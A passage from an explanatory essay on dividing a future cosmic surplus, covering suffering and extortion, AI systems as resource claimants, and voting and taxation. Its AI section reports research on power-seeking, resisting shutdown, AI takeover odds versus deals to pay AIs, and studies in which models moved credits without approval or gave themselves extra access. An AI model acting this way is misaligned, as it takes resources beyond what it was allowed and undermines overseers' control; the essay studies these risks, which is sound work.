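The ratio r combines a fact about minds with a moral judgement. Suppose that the worst galaxies hold suffering five times as intense as the happiness in the best ones, and that suffering counts six times as much as equally intense happiness. Then r is 30, and suffering created with 3.2% of resources can cancel the happiness created with the other 96.8%. If 8 million people with open-ended wants bought the surplus in equal shares, about 260,000 of them, or one in 31,000 people worldwide, could do this. With only 8,000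 buyers, about 260 could.

| How much suffering counts against equal happiness | Share that cancels the rest, if equally intense | Share, if suffering is five times as intense |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 17% |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 6% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 2% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 0.2% |
| No happiness can make up for it | Any | Any |

Classical utilitarians belong in the top row. On their view, a few per cent could cancel the rest only if suffering is far easier to produce than happiness. Participants in the study by Caviola and colleagues wanted, on average, about three happy people for each unhappy one, which puts them in the second row. MacAskill's tentative weights reach the third row, and the people in the pilot study who wanted a hundred happy people for each unhappy one belong in the fourth.

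The middle column may be nearer the truth than the last one. Evolution may have made the worst pain stronger than the best pleasure, since a fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring while a good meal helps it only slightly. Someone designing minds from scratch wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. But the table is based on the assumption that everyone who isn't doing harm is doing as much good as possible. If nine-tenths of the galaxies held only shrines and collector's items, the share needed to cancel the good would fall by about nine-tenths.

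Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think one person's happiness can't make up for another's agony. They would object to a single torture chamber among any number of happy galaxies. They would see the power station's worth of punishment as a catastrophe, even though it would barely change the total for someone who adds everything up.

A future could also contain a great deal of suffering without any malice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) describes settlers who spread wild animals to new planets, scientists who simulate evolution with all its pain, and useful programs that happen to suffer. It gives a rough probability of 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate ignores happiness, so on most moral views it doesn't imply that settlement would be bad overall. But it suggests that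 keeping galaxies away from sadists would not be enough to prevent suffering.

### Threats and extortion

People can also profit by threatening to cause suffering that they don't want. Suppose the shrine builder threatens to fill one of his galaxies with misery unless an altruist gives him some of hers. She has 100 galaxies full of happy people. If r is 30, the misery would be as bad to her as losing 30 of her galaxies, so she would be better off handing over 29. Four people making the same threat could take everything she has.

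A threat over what happens in a galaxy works because the person making it cares little about the outcome and the target cares a great deal. In most trades, such a difference benefits both sides, but extortion is different. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about animals, gives her resources. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never been involved.

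People who are content with their share have little reason to extort anyone. But after the sales that the surplus argument predicts, most galaxies would belong to people who still want more, and each of them could gain many galaxies by risking one.

The altruist might refuse the shrine builder's demand because she doubts that he would carry out his threat. Once she has refused, he would gain nothing by carrying it out and would lose a galaxy of shrines. To be believed, he has to bind himself beforehand, perhaps by sending a probe with instructions that he can't change. A sadist doesn't need to bind himself because he would enjoy carrying out the threat, and a fanatic may think that the victims deserve it. But their promises are harder to believe. Nazi Germany, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it two years later. Someone who gives a fanatic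 resources in exchange for leaving a galaxy alone may therefore lose both the resources and the galaxy.

### Which moral views lose most

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future would be if carrying out threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources. The answer depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad.

Some views are bounded, meaning that value has a maximum, which a large enough civilization can nearly reach. Suppose x resources produce value of 1 − e^(−x/s), the curve for a satiable want, and a civilization with resources of 1,000s uses 990s for good and 10s for equally efficient harm. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, 980s remains and the total is almost exactly 1. If we apply the curve to good and bad separately, each comes to almost exactly 1 and the total is about zero. If the good levels off but the bad keeps growing in proportion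 to resources, the total is about −9.

| Moral view | Chance of a mostly great future if people carry out some threats |
|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bad from good first, weighs them about equally | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracts bad from good first, gives bad much more weight | Unlikely |
| Bounded, counts good and bad separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
| Unbounded, weighs good and bad about equally | Uncertain |
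| Unbounded, gives bad much more weight | Unlikely |

Views that count good and bad separately are easy to satisfy, because a small share of the galaxies provides nearly all the good possible on these views. But this also makes them surprisingly vulnerable to harm, because the remaining galaxies can't add enough good to make up for it.

Scope-sensitive altruists usually have unbounded views, and they could lose most of their resources by paying extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Forethought notes that people with the right moral view may also be less willing to threaten others, in which case they would pay extortion without collecting any. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because people who learn about threats may become more likely to make them.

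### Refusing, bargaining and banning

One response is to refuse every threat. Suppose an altruist who is known to give in receives ten threats and gives up five galaxies each time, losing 50. An altruist who is known to refuse receives only one threat. There is a 50% chance that the other side carries it out, which would be as bad to her as losing 30 galaxies, so her expected loss is 15. This is more than the five galaxies she would lose by giving in to that threat, but less than 50, because she attracts fewer threats. The policy fails against people who enjoy carrying out threats, and against anyone who committed to carrying out a threat before learning that she never gives in.

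She also has to tell threats from sincere plans. A sadist who sincerely wants to build a torture park might give it up in return for a better galaxy, and the trade would leave both of them happier. But if she makes this trade, other people will announce plans for torture parks they never wanted. His plan is sincere if he would build the park even if nobody offered him anything to stop, and he may be the only one who knows whether he would.

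Tobias Baumann has suggested another defence, a surrogate goal. The altruist could train herself to mind something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact size, as much as she minds suffering. An extorter could then get just as much from her by threatening to make spheres. If she refused and he carried out the threat, he would make platinum spheres instead of causing suffering across a galaxy. For this to work, he has to believe that she really minds the spheres.

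The most direct remedy is to ban torture and extortion. Most buyers would lose very little from a ban on torture, since they never planned any. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends a similar bargain, in which people who fear suffering should let others settle space in exchange for safeguards, because those who press ahead will end up with most of the power anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable and acceptable to everyone. People who expected to gain from threats would have reason to oppose it.

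A ban would have to apply to results as well as motives, or it would miss the scientist whose simulations suffer. That requires a legal definition of suffering that covers minds unlike any that exist today, and inspectors who can see inside the computers running those minds. If a sadist used one star in a galaxy of 100 billion, inspectors who checked a million stars at random would have one chance in 100,000 of finding him. Spot checks could still catch someone who filled half a galaxy with misery, which may satisfy people who weigh total good against total bad. Those who think that nothing can make up for one person's agony would want an inspector at every star, perhaps an AI carried on every probe.

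The enforcer must also be strong enough to stop an owner who resists, and quick enough to act before the owner carries out a threat. A tyrant would value control of such a force more than owning galaxies. A fanatic could also use it to forbid more uses of resources, and he might not need to seize power if a majority shared his dislikes. The rules would therefore have to limit what the enforcer may look for as well as what owners may do, and those limits would have to be very hard to change.

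## AI agents as claimants

AI systems could compete with people for the surplus. An AI might have aims of its own that use up resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this field. It might gather resources because they help with almost any aim, even one that needs very few. Or it might buy and sell claims for a human owner.

An AI broker adds no new wants, because whatever it buys belongs to its owner. It can still change who ends up with the surplus if it misjudges what the owner wants. A broker told to get the best deal might hold out for a price that its contented owner doesn't care about, or keep buying galaxies for her. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the judgments that large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, make about what people want. If a model estimates that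 someone would pay $300 for one item and $200 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $100 to swap the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could accurately summarize the models' judgments. A broker with this fault might sell a galaxy at one price and buy it back at a higher one because somebody phrased the offer differently.

### Resources as a means to other ends

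The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without careful design, it would resist being switched off, because it could no longer win games, and it would try to acquire resources such as computers, because they would help it play better. Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent agent, whatever its final goal, will probably have reason to survive, keep its goals intact, improve its abilities and gather resources. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence.

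An AI agent may keep claiming resources even if its goal has a limit. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may go on building equipment to check. Suppose filling another galaxy with equipment would raise its confidence by one part in a trillion. The AI would buy hardly any galaxies if it had to pay for them, but it would take them all if they were free, because it doesn't get bored and a tiny gain is better than none.

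Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They treated each way of assigning the rewards as a possible goal and asked which action would be best under most goals. Suppose shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best for a patient agent under 90% of goals. Money and energy keep options open in the same way.

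The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the best action. The result about final states also requires the agent to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Critics object that developers don't draw goals at random, and that a trained model may not pursue reward at all, let alone perfectly. Turner himself has criticized people who cite the theorem as evidence about trained systems. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that don't act optimally, but only if changing the agents' settings could easily redirect them towards other outcomes.

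The theorem has another limitation for the surplus argument. It counts the goals under which an action is best but ignores how much better the action is than the alternatives. An AI that gains almost nothing by taking a galaxy counts the same as one that gains everything it wants. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that most AIs would outbid an altruist.

### When an AI would claim what people leave idle

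People content with a small share might neither use nor sell their galaxies, especially if selling claims were banned. An AI with an open-ended aim would then be the obvious claimant, because it could still use more galaxies after most human owners had all they wanted, and it wouldn't have to outbid anyone.

An AI that wanted galaxies would need some way to get them. No country currently lets an AI own property in its own name. A new law could change that, and in the meantime an AI might work through a company or a cooperative person. Otherwise it would need enough power to take the galaxies, in which case human property rights might not survive anyway.

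The AI would also have to care about the very distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit 100 years away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today, and any benefit from Andromeda would be millions of years away. An AI that aims only for a high score on its current task would gain nothing from another galaxy, though it might seize the computer that records the score.

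Very few AIs would have to meet these conditions. A single one could copy itself onto every probe it launched, and the copies that expanded most could then control a growing share of the surplus.

### AIs that want little

Developers could instead try to build AIs that are easy to satisfy. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of n. If n copies fit in a trillionth of the universe, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, the AI values that 10% chance a hundred billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

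If n is far more than the universe can hold, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and doubling those resources might not double the chance of a discovery. Salamon suggests that most possible AIs may therefore have a weaker drive for resources than one would expect.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is the curve for a satiable want, with the scale of needs, s, set at $100. Economists call an agent with this curve risk-averse because it prefers a guaranteed modest sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

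Suppose an AI thinks that it could take over the universe with probability q and would get nothing if it failed. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it the promised sum x with probability p, and otherwise to pay nothing. It cooperates when

p·(1 − e^(−x/s)) > q, or equivalently x > −s·ln(1 − q/p).

An AI with linear preferences cooperates only if people offer it more than q/p of the universe. The table compares the two, with dollar amounts rounded up.

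| Chance that takeover succeeds (q) | Chance that people pay (p) | Offer needed if s is $100 | Offer needed if preferences are linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 | 20% of the universe |
| 50% | 100% | $70 | 50% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | 51% | None is enough | None is enough |

If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The linear AI in the same row would leave everyone else with 2% of the universe, and it would have little reason to believe people would keep such a large promise.

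An AI with diminishing returns to resources can still require a large payment to cooperate. Suppose an AI has logarithmic utility, a failed takeover leaves it with $1, and a successful one brings resources worth $10^30. If it has a 50% chance of success, it would want a guaranteed $10^15 to cooperate, about twice the value of everything people own today. If it has a 10% chance, $1,000 would be enough. Because its utility has no upper limit, the payment it requires depends on the size of the prize as well as its chance of success.

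The ceiling doesn't have to be very low, though. If s were $1 million, the AI would treat a gamble over $1,000 almost as a linear agent would, and the $394 in the table would become $3.94 million, or a wage of about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks that could still be worth paying for superintelligent work. Too low a ceiling causes a different problem, because an AI with s at $1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

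In a market for galaxies, AIs whose wants have a ceiling would sell willingly. They would also avoid risky investments, so Forethought thinks they could hardly grow rich by saving, as patient investors do. But even if each AI were cheap to satisfy, a large number of them could be expensive. If a trillion copies each needed $394 and cared only about their own pay, satisfying them all would cost $394 trillion, nearly four-fifths of the world's assets. If each copy cared as much about the others' pay as its own, paying one of them would be enough.

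### Paying AIs and making agreements

Forethought proposes paying AIs in money or computing time and letting them spend it on whatever they want, subject to safety checks. Points on a scoreboard would be cheaper, but an AI might be content with its points and still want the universe's resources for making paperclips.

The AI also has to believe that people will pay, which is hard to arrange because developers control nearly everything an AI sees and often test it with fake offers. Forethought's suggestions include personal promises, a charitable trust legally required to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and the property rights that Assadi favours. Small payments make it possible to build a long record of kept promises. Once an AI trusts its developers more than anyone else, a rival may be unable to bribe it. If an AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and a rival is no more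 than 50% likely to pay, it will stay with the developers even if the rival offers the whole universe.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs whatever they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as they aren't caught undermining human control. If an AI wants high scores, developers could record the top score for each task without using it to change the model people rely on. Suppose this gives the AI 99% of the most it could get from such rewards, and it is 90% confident that developers will keep their word. It would then attempt a takeover to get high scores only if it put its chance of success above about 89%.

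Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than providing it. When the researcher at Redwood Research offered rewards to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, it generally denied having hidden wants. In one of two trials, it refused to choose between the options. In the other, it reluctantly picked a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing its task, and the researcher donated the $55. These answers don't settle whether the model had hidden wants, because an AI concealing them might have answered the same way.

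Redwood Research also warns that satisfying an AI's modest wants could leave it driven mainly by an ambitious one. If 90% of an AI's motivation is to get high scores and 10% is to gain power, an AI that has been given the scores will then act mostly to gain power. People in the spending model follow the same pattern.

Payment can't restrain an AI that is almost certain it could take over, so developers might make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal bad aims or to help make later systems safe. Critics point out that an AI content with a small share might not stay content. If it expected to fight a hostile rival, it could find more resources extremely valuable again, even if it needed little in peacetime.

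It is also unclear whether an AI's caution about small gambles would extend to a chance of ruling the universe. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested a small part of this question by training Qwen3-8B, a small model, to avoid risk when the stakes were low. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. But these gambles were only described in text, and nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over.

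### What current models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure language models' preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility score to each outcome and checked how well the scores predicted the models' choices. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

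The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this tendency did not change with ability. More capable models mostly disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. When the researchers varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved, logarithmic curves often fitted the choices well. Taken literally, this means the models always wanted more but valued each addition less, though the quantities were not resources for the models to control. The researchers also asked about payments delayed by up to five years, but the answers are little evidence of whether a model would wait the much longer time needed to acquire a galaxy.

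The measured preferences depend on what a model is doing when it answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of outcomes mostly stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Choices about self-preservation were among the most sensitive to context. A single test therefore can't establish how much a model would give up for more resources.

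A model's preference for an outcome also may not motivate it to work harder for that outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted scores predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know about the offers preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, they kept the outcome the same and told the models to try hard in only one of two prompts. Judges preferred the work from that prompt 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work when told to.

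The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or may have tried their best with or without an offer. The offers also concerned people's lives and public policies, and included nothing for the models themselves. Still, an AI competing for galaxies would have to be willing to give something up or work for what it wants, and answers to a questionnaire don't show that willingness. The result also suggests that paying AIs to behave well may not work.

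*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models take more than they need when a task gives them the chance. Seven models managed a computer system over 2,800 tasks, and AI judges looked for signs of power-seeking, such as hoarding resources or giving themselves extra access. After correcting for the judges' errors, the researchers estimated rates from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The judges detected power-seeking every time the models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to the judges missing obvious cases.

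In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model short of computing budget could move credits from another team without the required approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of them. The other eight models took them in about 2% of their trials. When the researchers blocked the honest way to finish a task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, but telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results better fit an AI that gathers resources to finish a job than one that wants them for itself. The researchers add that the models weren't necessarily planning against human interests.

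### Minds that gain more from resources

An AI could also have a moral claim to the surplus, whether or not it wanted any. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom describe possible digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than people do. They might need fewer resources to run, think faster, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. If a digital mind were as happy as a happy person but used 0.02 watts instead of a brain's 20, the energy for one brain could support a thousand such minds.

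The idea resembles Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gains so much from everything it consumes that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom think people might avoid such a stark choice. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans the rest. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, giving digital minds 99.99% is almost as good as giving them everything. Each human would still have about 12,500 stars, on the low estimate of how many are reachable, and many people might find that nearly as good as humans having everything.

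Demanding resources is different from having a moral claim to them. An AI that felt nothing and wanted only to make paperclips could demand every galaxy without deserving any of them, while a blissful mind whose wants were easily met might ask for nothing. Someone who wanted to maximize wellbeing would still have reason to give the blissful mind more resources if it could benefit from them, or to use them to create other minds like it. People who think only existing beings have claims could avoid owing such minds anything by never creating them, but would owe them something once they existed.

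Nobody knows whether any AI has experiences, or how to compare them with ours if it does. Forethought says one reason to pay AIs far more than the minimum is that they might matter morally. An AI trained to be satisfied with 10 cents a day won't compete for the surplus, but if it could flourish with more, it still has a claim to more.

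## When people decide together

In a sale or a race, people act separately, and someone who cares only a little about a distant galaxy has little reason to do anything about it. If the same people vote, pay taxes or sign a contract together, their weak preferences can add up. A contented majority could then spend the surplus on something that none of them would pay for alone, or forbid anyone to use it.

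### A good that everyone wants a little

Suppose many people would like distant galaxies to hold happy civilizations, and would be equally pleased whoever paid for them. Forethought calls something that many people want in this way, for moral reasons, a moral public good. It traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him and that he gained just as much when somebody else paid to relieve it. He thought people might all be willing to help the poor if everyone else did too.

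Forethought's model is the earlier example with three wants, now applied to 10 billion people with $10,000 each. Every person has the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + 5·10⁻¹²·g,

where x is what she spends on basic comforts, y is what she spends on private projects such as simulating herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar of private projects is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of the shared good.

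As before, someone acting alone spends on basics until the value of another dollar spent on them, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar spent on private projects. She spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on private projects and nothing on the shared good.

Now suppose everyone agrees to contribute equally. For each dollar she gives, everybody else gives one too, so the shared good gets $10 billion. To her that is worth 10¹⁰ × 5·10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects, so she stops funding those. She buys basics until 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05, at x = 100. She spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good, whose total funding rises from nothing to $99 trillion.

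She gives up three-quarters of her comforts and all her simulations, but she is better off by her own standards. Her utility rises from 20 + 240 = 260 when everyone acts alone to 10 + 495 = 505 under the agreement. Gains from trade between two people with linear wants are usually smaller. Clara and David, who wanted bliss and wisdom, could each at most double what they had.

If she values a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, the agreement is worthwhile to her only if more than 5 billion people join. Forethought thinks people might plausibly value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and perhaps a few billion times. This is a problem for the surplus argument, because selling first could rule out an agreement that everyone would have welcomed before the sale. Suppose people value private projects a million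 times as much as shared ones. An agreement among 8 billion owners would fund the shared good, but if 8,000 buyers already owned nearly everything, they wouldn't fund it, because an agreement among them would multiply each dollar only 8,000-fold.

The people in this model always want more private projects, so they aren't content with a small share. Without such projects, each would spend her whole $10,000 on basics when acting alone, because the last dollar would still be worth 0.005 to her. She would need about $10²², roughly 20 million times the combined wealth of everyone on Earth today, before she gave anything by herself. Under an agreement, she would still stop at $100 of basics and give the rest.

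### Where the result fails

People who always spend a fixed share of their budget on each thing they want would not change their spending because of the agreement, however much cheaper it made the shared good.

Spreading wealth widely can also reduce spending on shared goods if the owners can't coordinate. Suppose 10,000 people each have the utility function √x + 0.1√g, where x is the person's own consumption and g is total spending on a shared good. A single ruler with the same utility function who owned everything would spend 1% of it on the shared good. If the 10,000 people owned equal parts and acted separately, they would spend a total of 0.0001%, because each would still have pressing uses for their small budget. If they could make an agreement, they would spend 99%.

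For some preferences, a ruler funds more than even a coordinated public. Forethought's example is

u = min(1, x) + k·g,

where k lies between 0 and 1. A person with this utility function wants one unit for herself very much and has no use for a second. Take 10 people with 30 units between them, and let k be 0.05. A ruler would keep one unit and spend 29 on the shared good. If the 10 people decide together, a unit from each is worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to every one of them, which is less than the 1 they get from meeting their own needs. They therefore meet their needs first and spend 20.

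The ruler puts more into the shared good only because he leaves nine people with nothing, and the gap shrinks as the surplus grows. If 8 billion people each had half a galaxy and kept 1% of it, the public would still put 99% of everything into the shared good. They wouldn't need an agreement to do this, because people with no private wants left have nothing else to spend their share on. Agreements matter most for people who are nearly content, or whose private wants never run out.

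### Getting people to pay

A voluntary agreement is hard to keep because each person does better by letting the others pay. The table shows one person's utility in Forethought's model.

| | Everyone else acts alone | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| She acts alone | 260 | 755 |
| She pays $9,900 | 10 | 505 |

Whatever the others do, she gains by keeping her money. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 260.

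One remedy is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If it requires every signature, nobody gains by refusing, but one stubborn or careless person among 10 billion can block it. Requiring only 90% allows for some refusals, but then each person may expect the contract to take effect without her signature.

Suppose 100 million people each value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, and a contract commits each signer to pay $1 if at least 90 million people sign. If 90 million sign, everyone gets $900 worth of benefit. But a person's signature makes a difference only if exactly 89,999,999 others sign, and if people decide independently, the chance of that is at most about one in 7,500. Her signature is therefore worth at most about 12 cents, and it costs her $1 whenever the contract takes effect. Forethought calculates that such a contract would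 go through about once in 100,000 attempts. If people valued the good a hundred times as much, it would go through 99% of the time.

Forethought looked at several refinements, such as a small payment to signers if the contract fails, and found that they had similar problems. Advanced technology might make matters worse, because someone who expected an offer could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good. Nobody would then ask her to pay, and she would still get what she used to want.

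A stranger proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds. It assumes that the universe, or a collection of universes, contains huge numbers of beings who reason much as we do but whom we can never contact. When one of them funds a shared good, she gets evidence that the others are doing so too, and some decision theorists think she should take this evidence into account when choosing. She would then have no reason to free-ride, and even a dictator would have others to cooperate with. But this works only for people who accept that decision theory and believe their decisions are correlated with those of these distant beings. Forethought's three authors disagree about how large the gains would be.

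They currently think taxation is the best approach, with power spread widely and a government that can make everyone pay for what voters choose. The drawback is that some people will have to pay for things they don't value.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

If enough people join, the outcome depends heavily on what the shared good is and hardly at all on how much each person cares about it. Forethought would rather people spent the resources on themselves than coordinated on punishing wrongdoers excessively or on leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it regards as having no value. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

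People might also pass over the most widely shared goal for a narrower one. Forethought imagines a nationalist who gets 0.01 units of value from each dollar spent on her nation and 0.0001 from each dollar spent on a good that everyone in the world wants. An agreement with a billion fellow nationalists gives her 10 million units for each dollar she contributes, while an agreement with all 10 billion people gives her only 1 million, so she will join the nationalists. In the same way, humans might agree to fill galaxies with minds like their own even if other kinds of mind could be much happier on the same resources.

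### When a majority forbids

Voters can also stop other people from using the surplus. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. They cite laws in most rich countries that make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most people have little interest in these drugs, a minority values them highly, and the harm to society is arguably small.

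A simple vote doesn't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 999 people would each pay $1 to keep a galaxy empty, and one person would pay $60,000 to settle it. She could outbid their combined $999 in a market, but she would lose a vote 999 to 1. The majority would also give up almost nothing by banning settlement, since they had no plans for the galaxy.

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay, compares such voters to residents who oppose new housing near their homes ("NIMBY" stands for "not in my back yard"). Cosmic NIMBYs would want a smaller population because they think a less crowded universe would be better for the people already in it. The people who would gain from a larger future don't exist yet, so they can't vote, whereas would-be buyers and developers have some say in a local housing dispute. The essay adds that everyone objects to bulldozing a neighbourhood,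 but few people protest its failure to double in size.

There are serious reasons to keep the population small. More people means more interests that can clash, and if many of them want a private planet, a large population will leave some disappointed. Many people also reject the repugnant conclusion, the idea that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. If only total welfare counts, a world of a trillion people with one unit each is better than a world of a billion people with 100 units each. Someone who thinks the smaller world is better has a moral reason to limit growth. The essay suggests that self-interest may also play a part, because people comparing the two worlds tend to imagine living in the small one and losing it.

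A larger world might be at least as good to live in, though. It could have more art, faster science and more kinds of community to choose from. Minds that could edit their own tastes might choose ones that were easy to satisfy. A commenter on the essay points out that the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give every living person a solar system. Nobody would have to give up any comfort to settle other galaxies, so a ban on settling them would have to rest on something more like taste. People might find an untouched universe more beautiful than one full of joy, or feel uneasy about owning far more than everyone else.

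Some people want to preserve wilderness for its own sake, or think that nobody should settle other planets until humanity has learned to look after this one. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that people use at most an eighth of the solar system's materials. The paper presents this as a prudent upper limit, not an argument against growth. If use doubled every 20 years, it would go from an eighth to everything in 60 years, which is not long to change how an economy operates. The paper rejects limits of a sixteenth or a thirty-second because a small error in the estimated growth rate could then cause a large error in predicting when overuse would begin.

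This reasoning doesn't carry over well to galaxies. Settlers spreading out at a steady speed have reached an eighth of a sphere's volume when they are halfway to its edge. If the whole journey takes 10 billion years, they still have 5 billion years in which to stop.

A better reason to wait is that a later generation can lift a ban but may be unable to call back settlers who have left for another galaxy. Only a tiny fraction of galaxies drifts out of reach each year, so a ban lasting a few centuries would sacrifice little. But a majority that gains nothing from space may never bother to lift it.

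### The liberal case

In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argue that people should govern the far future with the institutions that rich democracies already use. Markets would allocate resources, and elected governments would correct market failures. They oppose radical new institutions because we can't foresee which problems will arise, and markets and elections have a long record of adapting to surprises.

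Their case for markets starts from a standard result in economics. When a market is competitive and free of failures such as pollution, no change in who has what can benefit one person without hurting another. A government that dislikes the result can redistribute wealth and let people trade again. Even a perfect AI planner could at best reach a similar outcome more efficiently. Prices also reveal information that people can't put into words, because buyers show what they want only when they face a choice.

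Goldstein and Salib suspect that people with linear wants would still have something to trade. One civilization could specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computing power, and trade would let each get more out of its galaxies. This might help Clara and David, who disagree about what to make but could both use better engines. The gains would end once both had the best technology physics allows, unless discoveries never run out.

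But it is a market failure that nobody in a market pays for the shared good. To address it, Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy, particularly the political incentives of leaders. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $100 million. If he needs 5 billion voters, he can give each only $20, and he would do better to spend the money on a public good that each voter values at $50.

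This argument could become stronger as people grow richer. A contented voter has little use for another $20, so even a weak wish to see galaxies used well might decide her vote. But her contentment might equally free her to vote out of loyalty to her party or religion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about voting that mainly signals group membership.

Another argument for democracy is that voters can notice when things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when there will be more uncertainty and rulers might live for thousands of years. The argument is weaker for distant galaxies. Voters on Earth would learn of a disaster in Andromeda 2.5 million years after it happened, and their new government's orders would take at least as long to arrive.

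Goldstein and Salib also object to long pauses. At 3% annual growth, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to spend 200 years reflecting before anything changed would have to block even modest growth. This is a good objection to a general pause, but it is much weaker against a pause that covers only other galaxies, since nothing useful would reach Earth from them for millions of years.

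One suggestion for protecting minorities is to change the voting rules or put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary laws, as the US Bill of Rights does. A constitution could guarantee owners the right to settle their galaxies, provided they obey a ban on cruelty. It would also have to define who can vote. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters and win. Possible solutions include denying the vote to AIs that simply do what their owners want, and capping AIs' combined share of the vote.

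### Sale, vote and tax compared

In a group of 1,000 people with one claim each, 999 want only a hundredth of a claim for themselves and would mildly like the rest to hold happy civilizations. The last person wants as much as she can get. Under the first rule, people may sell their claims freely. Under the second, the majority votes to limit everyone to a hundredth of a claim. Under the third, the majority votes to take 90% of every claim for the shared good, and people may sell what is left.

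| Rule | Contented people use | The last person uses | Shared good | Left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 10 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority ban | 10 | almost 0 | 0 | 990 |
| Tax | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0 |

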